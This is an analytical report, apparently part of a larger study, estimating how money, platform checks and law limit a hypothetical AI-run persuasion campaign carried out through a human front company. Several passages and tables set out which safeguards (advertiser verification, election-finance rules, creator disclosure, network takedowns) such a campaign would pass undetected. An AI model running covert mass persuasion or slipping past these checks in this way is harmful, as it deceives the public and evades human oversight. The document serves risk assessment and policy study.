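Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. If they had estimated a 90% chance for each of 100 advertisers, Meta would have let all 100 continue, including about 90 fraudsters, to avoid banning about ten honest businesses.

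Meta charged likely scammers more in its ad auctions when they fell below its threshold for a ban. A persuader under suspicion might face the same treatment. If the penalty raised Maria's price from $10 to $15 per 1,000 impressions, her $10 million would buy 667 million impressions instead of a billion. Unlike a ban, the penalty would still let her buy twice as many impressions by spending twice as much, so money would still be the limit.

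Meta was also more lenient with large advertisers than with small ones. It didn't block a small advertiser until it had been flagged at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being shut down. In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers wasn't allowed to cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, though a spokesman, Andy Stone, said this wasn't a hard limit. A bank might examine Maria more closely as her spending grew, but Meta might have become more lenient with her.

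Meta said the documents gave a distorted picture. Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads, and declined to give a newer one. A senior Meta executive later told an industry conference that the true share was 3% to 4% (Oakes, *If you make $5bn a year from scam ads*, 2026). Meta also says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them (Help Net Security, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*, 2026).

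Misleading ads can reach many people before a platform removes them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that misleading health insurance ads aimed at older Americans had 215 million views in a year and earned Meta $14.3 million (Flash.gr's *H Meta πέτυχε έσοδα 14 εκατομμυρίων δολαρίων από διαφημίσεις με απάτες!*). The ads that Meta removed had already been viewed 72 million times. Each advertiser had an average of 151 ads removed, yet kept advertising. They paid about $67 per 1,000 views, nearly five times Synter's median price. The high price may have had nothing to do with penalties, since insurers compete hard for older customers.

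These findings are about fraud, and scammers are unusually determined to get past checks. But Maria would probably meet less resistance than they did because, unlike a scam ad, an honest ad about tax policy doesn't break Meta's rules.

### Wider verification

Meta has since verified more of its advertisers. Verified advertisers brought in 55% of its advertising revenue in 2024 and 70% by the end of 2025. Meta wants the share to reach 90% during 2026, according to Tech Times' *Meta Launches Major AI Crackdown on Facebook, Instagram Scams* (2026). In November 2026, a Meta policy director in Turkey said that half of its advertisers had been verified (Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026)). The verified share of revenue can be higher than the verified share of advertisers because big advertisers are more likely to be verified and bring in most of the money.

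Meta's staff estimated that the company could introduce universal verification in any country within six weeks. They expected it to cost about $2 billion in total, plus up to 4.8% of Meta's revenue, lost from advertisers it would have to turn away. Meta chose to wait until governments required verification.

Taiwan made verification compulsory, and its government says that investment scam ads fell by 96%. Taiwan also introduced its own scanning system and a website for reporting fraud, so the fall can't all be attributed to verification. In Meta's tests, scam ads immediately fell by up to 29% in countries with compulsory verification, but many of the blocked ads ran in other countries instead.

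In Taiwan, unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones, so verification is useful but still lets many bad ads through. It works best against people who can't or won't give a real name. An AI working through Maria wouldn't need forged documents, but an AI acting alone would struggle to pass verification without them. Consultants hired by Meta found that some Chinese advertisers were already using AI to forge documents.

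Governments are pushing for more checks. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on large platforms, by doing too little about scam ads. It wants Meta to identify more reliably who is behind its ads (Associated Press' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*). The Commission could fine Meta up to 6% of its annual revenue, or more than $12 billion. Meta rejects the finding. In the United States, Rhode Island sued Meta in October, and a bill in Congress would make platforms verify advertisers (IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew*).

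### When an ad counts as political

The EU has the strictest rules on political advertising, and platforms have responded by restricting it even further. Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, requires political ads to carry a label and identify the sponsor. People must consent before anyone uses their personal data to target them with these ads. Sponsors from outside the EU can't buy political ads in the three months before an election or referendum.

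Google and Meta both stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than comply with the regulation, which they said created legal uncertainty and imposed unworkable requirements. No one, including Maria, can now legitimately buy a political ad from them there. A bigger budget or a truthful account of who she is wouldn't change that. The ban depends on Google and Meta recognising which ads are political, and some probably get through. Maria could turn to television or newspapers, which would have to apply the regulation's ordinary rules.

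American law mainly regulates the source of the money. Foreign governments, foreign companies and people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents can't spend money on American elections, directly or through someone else. An AI isn't any of these, so legality depends on which person or company supplied the money. An American company that spent its own earnings would normally comply even if an AI had done the work.

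A company that secretly passed on money from abroad would break the law, but officials would have to discover the connection before they could enforce it. The Tennessee company that allegedly took nearly $10 million from Russian state media had published almost 2,000 videos before prosecutors announced charges.

Federal law also requires paid online ads that tell people how to vote in a federal election to name who paid for them. Maria could easily comply by putting her company's name on the ad. Much persuasion isn't about elections, as the table shows. The table is based on the assumption that an ordinary company buys the ads online.

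| Message | US disclaimer | US ban on foreign money | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vote for Jones" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Ask your representative to support the tax bill" | Generally no | Generally no | Yes |
| "Data centres bring jobs to small towns" | No | No | Depends on its purpose |
| "Our chatbot is safe for children" | No | No | No |

The last two messages could still affect an election by changing what voters think about an industry before any candidate mentions it. Consumer law requires product claims to be truthful, but it doesn't limit how many people can see them. An AI working to change attitudes over several years could stay outside most election law without hiding anything.

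### Paid posts without a label

American rules are weaker for paid creators than for advertising. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, extended its disclaimer rules for online ads in 2023 but exempted posts that creators are paid to make on their own accounts. According to *How to Close the Federal Election Commission's Dark Money Loophole* (Weber, 2026), the FEC reasoned that these creators are individuals expressing themselves. Two commissioners objected that influencers must disclose when they are paid to endorse toothpaste, so they should also have to disclose when they are paid to promote a candidate.

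Weber's main example is Chorus, a Democratic-aligned programme that offered creators $8,000 a month. According to a *WIRED* investigation he cites, the creators' contracts forbade them to reveal the arrangement. A Senate bill, the PAID Act, would let the FEC require disclosure, but it hadn't come to a vote by September 2026.

Only California and Texas require creators to disclose payments from political campaigns, according to Austin's *California may fine content creators who don't disclose they were paid* (2026). Texas adopted its rule after an agency paid creators to defend Ken Paxton, then the state's attorney general, during his impeachment in 2023. Infobae's *California estrena la primera ley con sanción real para influencers* (2026) describes enforcement in Texas as limited.

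California's law also dates from 2023. When creators failed to disclose payments from Tom Steyer's campaign for governor, the state could only ask a court to make them comply. By September, three months after Steyer lost the primary, California's Fair Political Practices Commission had closed one investigation of his campaign, while another remained open. California Political Review's *California tightens disclosure rules for influencers who post political ads* (2026) also lists a complaint about the undisclosed posts as unresolved.

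A new California law, AB 1130, allows fines of up to $5,000 per undisclosed post from 1 January 2027. The creator and the campaign are jointly liable, so the state can collect the whole fine from either (Mondaq's *California Expands Liability For Undisclosed Paid Political Influencers*). If the state fined one undisclosed post in 100 the full $5,000, the average cost would be $50 per post. That would more than double the price of a $30 video by an ordinary person, but would add less than 1% to the roughly $7,200 that Josh Greene received for each of his. The fines could therefore discourage a campaign from buying hundreds of cheap hidden posts without much affecting what it pays famous creators.

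Maria could comply by having her creators disclose the payments. The posts might then persuade fewer people, but she could buy as many as before. The California law would cover her tax campaign only if the campaign concerned a state or local candidate or ballot measure and the money came from a campaign committee.

### Hidden networks and open accounts

Platforms remove accounts that mislead people about who runs them. Meta uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for groups of accounts that work together and rely on fake identities. Investigators look for signs of common control, such as shared technical details, accounts created at the same time, or identical posts made within seconds of each other. Platforms can remove a whole network even if each post would have been acceptable from a real person.

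Account removals limit campaigns that depend on many fake accounts. In the NATO centre's latest test, platforms removed half of the fake accounts within five weeks. Replacements are cheap, but a larger network gives investigators more links to find, and a campaign can lose every account at once. But enforcement is uneven. The European Commission found that Meta hadn't introduced or adapted measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, according to Help Net Security.

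Maria's company can buy a billion impressions from one verified account in its own name, so she doesn't need a network of accounts. The company doesn't hide that it owns the account, and investigators looking for accounts under common control would find only that one.

Platforms also have rules about AI, but these mostly concern content. Google and Meta require political advertisers to disclose realistic images or sound made or altered with AI. Such a label would show viewers that a picture was artificial, but not that an AI had planned the campaign. Disclosing that role might make little difference anyway, since the chatbot in Chen and colleagues' experiment was just as persuasive when it said it was an AI.

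### People who might ask questions

A large campaign also deals with people who can refuse to work for it, but the evidence on how many do is discouraging. When Horwitz told three advertising agencies that he wanted to run ads that broke Meta's rules, all three agreed to help. Two were in a directory of partners that Meta described as trusted experts. His ads promised a 10% weekly return and reached more than 20,000 people before he explained that they were a test. Meta took down the directory and began a review after Reuters contacted it.

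Agencies earn more when their clients spend more, so they have little reason to ask awkward questions. At a 10% commission, Maria's $10 million would earn an agency $1 million. Creators were also willing to work for a consultancy that NewsGuard invented. A reputable agency would have more to lose from a scandal and might turn down an unknown company with $10 million. But it would check whether Maria was real and could pay, and she would pass both checks.

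US broadcasters must keep public records of ads about candidates and national issues. The records name the buyer and its chief executives or directors. WKAR used such files to compare ad prices in Michigan. The files would accurately show that Maria's company paid for her tax ads, but they might not lead anyone to the AI.

Creators and employees can talk, even when a contract forbids it. Maggie Reed, who has about half a million followers, said that Steyer's campaign paid her and that she signed an agreement not to reveal the payment. She told the state anyway in May 2026, after his campaign accused her of failing to disclose payments from a rival. The Los Angeles Times' *Influencer files complaint against Steyer campaign, alleging violations* (2026) found that the campaign's filings described a $5,000 payment to her agency only as digital advertising. The campaign said it had paid for a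 meeting and left her to decide whether to post about it.

Each extra creator makes a leak more likely, just as each extra partner does. Spending more can't easily fix this, because it usually means trusting more creators. But most leaks would do Maria little harm, because her creators could reveal only that her company had paid them, unless they also knew about the AI.

Reporters are usually the last to find out about a deceptive advertiser. Beijing Tengze Technology was one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers worldwide, although more than half of its ads broke Meta's rules against deceptive practices. By the time Reuters looked for its headquarters, the company had closed, and its registered address did not exist.

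### Before the campaign or after it

Some of these checks can stop an ad before anyone sees it, while others apply only afterward. The table shows when each one mainly applies and whether it would stop Maria, who tells the truth about her company and uses its own money.

| Check | When it mainly works | Would it stop Maria? |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser verification | Before, or soon after the first ads | No |
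| Review of individual ads | Before and during | Only if an ad breaks the rules |
| EU withdrawal by Google and Meta | Before | Yes, for ads they recognise as political |
| TikTok's ban on political ads | Before | Yes, for ads it recognises as political |
| US ban on foreign election money | Afterwards | No |
| Creator disclosure laws | Afterwards | No |
| Removal of fake networks | During | No |
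| Agencies and creators | Before, if they ask | Occasionally |
| Leaks and journalism | Mostly afterwards | Not before many people have seen the ads |

One view is that these checks limit the size of a campaign whatever its budget. Running a larger campaign means dealing with more people and leaving more records. Verification, public ad libraries and broadcasters' files make it easier to see that an unfamiliar company has suddenly started advertising widely. Rivals and journalists have good reason to look into that, even if a platform that profits from the ads doesn't.

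The opposing view is that a registered company with a human signatory can meet nearly all the requirements and has to meet most of them only once. Verification costs roughly the same for a company spending $10,000 as for one spending $10 million. Meta rejected one vendor's price of at least $20 per advertiser as too expensive, but $20 is 0.0002% of Maria's budget. She would have to identify herself again if her company's details changed, but not each time she doubled her spending.

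The second view fits the evidence better for ordinary issues and products in the United States. No platform in the cases above refused a lawful advertiser for spending too much, and Meta was more patient with large advertisers that broke its rules. The first view is right about political ads in the EU, networks of fake accounts, and an AI with no human partner, which might fail verification before it had bought much advertising.

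Exposure could still limit a large campaign if it came early enough. Suppose journalists take six months to find out that an AI is behind Maria's ads, and the public reaction then ends the campaign. At $400,000 a month, she would have spent $2.4 million of her $10 million. At $2 million a month, she would have spent all of it a month before the story appeared. But spending that fast might attract attention sooner, and repeating the ads to the same people so quickly would probably persuade fewer of them per dollar. Discovery can be fast when the rules require disclosure and rivals are watching. In Steyer's case, two creators reported his posts within weeks of noticing them. Maria's tax campaign would file no campaign reports and might have no organised opponent, so discovery could take much longer.

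## The whole estimate, worked with numbers

Based on the advertising studies, spending $100,000 would persuade between 1,000 and 14,000 people, and spending another $100,000 would persuade about as many again. Doubling a $30 million budget would probably add fewer people than the first $30 million did, and doubling a $1 billion budget might add almost nobody. These totals, and all the others derived from them, are calculated from stated assumptions. Nobody has measured an AI-run campaign at any of these sizes.

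### Three budgets

The budgets are also assumptions, and each matches one way an AI could hold money. An AI with no principal might have $100,000, one working through a person or small company might have $30 million, and one inside a funded organisation might have $1 billion.

The sums assume that the whole budget goes on advertising at $50 per 1,000 impressions and that no opponent responds. The two costs per persuaded person come from Chen and colleagues. The cost is $100 if 1% of the effect they measured in a survey survives in ordinary viewing, and about $7 if 14% does. The published version of their paper keeps the $100, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

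| Cost per persuaded person | $100,000 | $30 million | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| About $7 | 14,000 | 4.3 million | 143 million |
| Ads have no effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is a realistic possibility in a presidential election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott and colleagues, 2026), which covers 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, reports no detectable effect from removing political ads in 2020, including on political knowledge, polarisation and campaign contributions. If the true effect is zero, doubling the budget persuades no additional people, and people's resistance to persuasion is the limit at every budget.

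The estimate of 143 million can't be right, because that is 55% of American adults and some of the others would already have agreed with the message. It is too high because $1 billion buys 20 billion impressions, or 77 for every adult, and the formula counts the 77th as persuading as many people as the first.

The survey's five-week effect of about 5 percentage points suggests a rough ceiling. Suppose advertising can reach 200 million adults, and that repeated showings in a feed can at best match one attentive viewing in a survey. The campaign could then persuade 5% of them, or 10 million people. If persuading each person cost $7, the campaign would reach that ceiling after spending $70 million, and the remaining $930 million would persuade no one else. At $100 per person, reaching the ceiling would take the whole $1 billion. A campaign with several good arguments might persuade more than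 10 million people, but it would have to find those arguments and pay to show them.

### Two real campaigns of similar size

*Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with an ad campaign that cost just under $100,000, almost exactly the smallest budget. In October 2021, the campaign showed YouTube users a 27-second video of Donald Trump recommending Covid-19 vaccines. The researchers chose 1,014 counties at random from areas where vaccination lagged. The video ran 11.6 million times and reached 6 million people, at $8.55 per 1,000 showings.

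Larsen and colleagues compared these counties with the ones that didn't get the ads, and estimated that the campaign led to 104,036 extra vaccinations at about $1 each. That is one extra vaccination for every 116 times an ad was shown, or 0.86%. The $7 estimate assumes a similar rate, 0.7%, so the lower price of these ads explains most of the difference in cost.

The result is much less certain than that match suggests. Larsen and colleagues couldn't rule out zero effect at the usual 95% confidence level. At the pessimistic end of their 90% range, each vaccination cost about $59, so $100,000 would buy only 1,700. Their message also came from Trump and went to people who mostly supported him, an unusual advantage that an unknown company taking its advice from an AI wouldn't have.

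The nearest comparison for the $30 million budget is a set of public health campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. *Digital Public Health Interventions at Scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2022) found that these cost about $3.41 per person whose stated beliefs they influenced. Another version of the paper, *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs*, reports 819 randomised experiments on campaigns that cost about $40 million in total and reached 2.1 billion people.

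This supports a cost nearer $7 than $100 for health messages, but it is weaker evidence about one sponsor spending $30 million in one country. The health campaigns belonged to 174 organisations and cost about 2 cents per person reached. Spending $30 million on 200 million Americans is 15 cents per person, so the same people would see the message far more often.

### Where one channel runs out

YouTube's forecast of 42 million viewers in a month allows an exact calculation for one channel. Showing the ad once to each viewer, at a CPM of $50 and with 1% of the survey effect surviving, gives:

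cost = 42 million × $50 / 1,000 = $2.1 million

people persuaded = 42 million × 0.0005 = 21,000

Up to $2.1 million, each extra dollar can reach somebody new, so money limits how many people a campaign can persuade. A campaign with $1.05 million would persuade 10,500 people, and doubling its budget would double that number.

Any spending on this channel beyond $2.1 million that month pays to show the message again to people who have already seen it. Chen and colleagues showed each person the message only once, so they didn't measure the effect of a second showing. Spending $4.2 million would persuade 42,000 people if the second showing works as well as the first, but only 21,000 if it has no effect.

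The crossover depends on the size of the audience and the price of reaching it. At $8.10 per 1,000, the top of Google's price range, it falls from $2.1 million to about $340,000. A more persuasive ad wouldn't change the crossover. If 14% of the survey effect survived, the campaign would persuade 294,000 viewers instead of 21,000, but at the original price it would still run out of new viewers at $2.1 million.

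### Doubling each budget

A campaign can delay this problem by using many channels. The next table assumes that the campaign spreads its ads evenly over 200 million adults, at $50 per 1,000 impressions and with 1% of the survey effect surviving. Nobody knows how quickly repeats lose their effect, so the table shows results under three assumptions. Each cell gives the number of people persuaded before and after doubling the budget, up to the ceiling of 10 million.

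| Budget | Showings per person | Repeats work equally well | Each works 95% as well as the last | Each works 80% as well as the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1, for 2 million people | 1,000 → 2,000 | 1,000 → 2,000 | 1,000 → 2,000 |
| $30 million | 3 | 300,000 → 600,000 | 285,000 → 530,000 | 244,000 → 369,000 |
| $1 billion | 100 | 10 million → 10 million | 1.99 million → 2 million | 500,000 → 500,000 |

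At $100,000, money limits any AI that can buy advertising. An AI with no principal probably can't buy it, because of identity requirements, until somebody agrees to sign for it.

Doubling a $30 million budget would raise the number of people persuaded by 51% to 100%, so money is still a limit at that level and may be the main one. This holds only if the campaign uses many channels. If it spent the whole $30 million on YouTube in one month, each viewer would see the ad about 14 times. If each showing worked 80% as well as the one before, doubling the budget would raise the number persuaded only from 101,000 to 105,000, because ad inventory and viewers' attention would be the limit.

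At $1 billion, money is no longer the limit in any of the three columns. In the first column, the campaign has reached the ceiling, so resistance is the limit. In the other two, people have seen the ad so often that showing it again has little effect. Prices would probably also rise, since $1 billion is more than half of what all campaigns together spent on digital advertising in the 2026 midterm cycle.

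The roughly constant returns in the television studies are the best reason to doubt this last result. At Spenkuch and Toniatti's $170 per vote, $1 billion would win about 5.9 million votes, well short of the ceiling, and more money would win more votes. But many of those votes might come from changes in turnout rather than changes in opinion. For an AI trying to change opinions with one message, resistance seems more likely than money to be the limit at $1 billion, though the evidence is inconclusive.

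### Which input matters most

The sensitivity table starts from the $7 estimate and a $100,000 budget, where the simple formula works best, and changes one input at a time. The shares of free views are assumptions, since no study gives a typical figure for a persuasion campaign.

| Input changed | From | To | Cost per person | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $7.14 | 14,000 |
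| CPM | $50 | $8.10 | $1.16 | 86,000 |
| CPM | $50 | $2.70 | $0.39 | 259,000 |
| Effect per impression | 0.7% | 0.05% | $100 | 1,000 |
| Effect per impression | 0.7% | 3% | $1.67 | 60,000 |
| Effect per impression | 0.7% | 0% | – | 0 |
| Organic share of views | none | half | $3.57 | 28,000 |
| Organic share of views | none | four-fifths | $1.43 | 70,000 |
| Persuasive skill | ordinary ad | 1.5 times as good | $4.76 | 21,000 |
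| Persuasive skill | ordinary ad | 2.3 times as good | $3.11 | 32,000 |

The effect per impression matters most. The result varies 60-fold across the experts' guesses about that effect, and the 2020 election experiment can't rule out an effect of zero. The result varies about 19-fold with the price of advertising, but a buyer can look up the price before spending anything. Organic reach could matter more than either if a post went viral. If 99% of views were free, the cost per person would fall a hundredfold, but nobody can plan on that.

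Persuasive skill matters least. The two values come from the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, in which AI models raised support for in-state tuition by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a human advocate's video. For the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9 points. This comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers used an adjusted result from their earlier study.

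Applying the whole advantage to an advertisement is generous, because the models in the first of the benchmark's two experiments typically wrote more than 600 words to each person, which no short ad can do. The advantage in conversation is large. Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48% of people who opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. But they also point out that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are per viewing. For mass persuasion, writing better may therefore help less than reaching more people.

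Analysts should avoid changing every input in the same direction at once. With the cheapest ads, the largest effect, four-fifths of views free and the greatest skill, $100,000 would persuade almost 13 million people at less than a cent each. No campaign described in the studies comes close to that result.

### Fifty thousand people

A narrow audience needs far less money. Suppose an AI wants to persuade the 50,000 people in one profession or one small district, and that narrow targeting doubles the price to $100 per 1,000 impressions. That price is an assumption. Ten showings each would cost:

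50,000 × 10 × $100 / 1,000 = $50,000

If each showing persuades 0.05% of viewers and repeat showings work as well as the first, the campaign persuades 250 people, at $200 each. At 0.7% per showing, the formula gives 3,500 people, but the 5% ceiling limits the total to 2,500, at $20 each. The campaign would reach this ceiling after about seven showings, having spent roughly $36,000.

Even 250 people can be enough. In a local ballot measure with 50,000 voters, 250 people switching sides would wipe out a one-point lead. In a profession, those 250 might include the members who write its guidelines.

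Money also stops being the limit much sooner. If each showing works 80% as well as the last, spending $50,000 persuades about 112 people at the lower rate, and spending another $50,000 persuades only 12 more. An AI with more money could switch to a more expensive channel. At the $9.40 per conversation estimated in "What accounts and paid staff cost", canvassers could talk to all 50,000 people for $470,000 if everybody answered the door. If those conversations had the average effect for ballot measures, they would win about 1,600 votes.

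A small group may also respond very differently from the public. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* notes that most research on digital platforms reports average effects, which can hide large effects on particular groups, and cites marketing studies in which targeted campaigns did much better than broad ones. But professionals may know the subject well and be harder to persuade than the average voter.

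### A checklist of errors

Analysts commonly make two errors with the results that platforms report. They count impressions as people, or they add up the audiences of several campaigns as if nobody saw more than one. *A Social Media Campaign to Promote COVID-19 Vaccination* describes a Nigerian programme that produced 58 million impressions through 245 campaigns, each of which reached 100,000 people on average. If every campaign had reached different people, the total would be 24.5 million. The researchers assumed complete overlap, which gives 1.9 million. Counting impressions as people would overstate the audience about 2-fold if the total were 24.5 million and 31-fold if it were 1.9 million.

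Platforms also measure whether people remember an ad, but making an ad memorable is easier than changing people's minds. In *Digital Health Communication and Vaccine Confidence in Mexico*, one campaign raised ad recall by 11.6 points. Among the campaigns that made people think vaccination was more important, the increase was only 1.4 to 3.2 points.

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Using the formula after the audience has run out | The total exceeds the number of persuadable people, or each person sees the ad dozens of times |
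| Counting impressions as people | The "reach" is larger than the platform's own count of unique viewers |
| Counting recall as persuasion | The survey asked whether people remembered the ad |
| Counting an average shift as converts | The result is in points on a 100-point scale, with no share of people who changed sides |
| Using an immediate effect as a lasting one | The only survey took place on the day people saw the message |
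| Discounting inattention twice | The sum combines a field result with a deduction for unseen ads |
| Judging by average cost | The average looks steady, but doubling the budget adds few people |
| Leaving out the uncertainty | The estimate is a single figure, with no range and no case where the effect is zero |
| Choosing every favourable value | The cost per person comes to a few cents or less |
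| Ignoring identity | The estimate names a budget but nobody who could open the advertising account |
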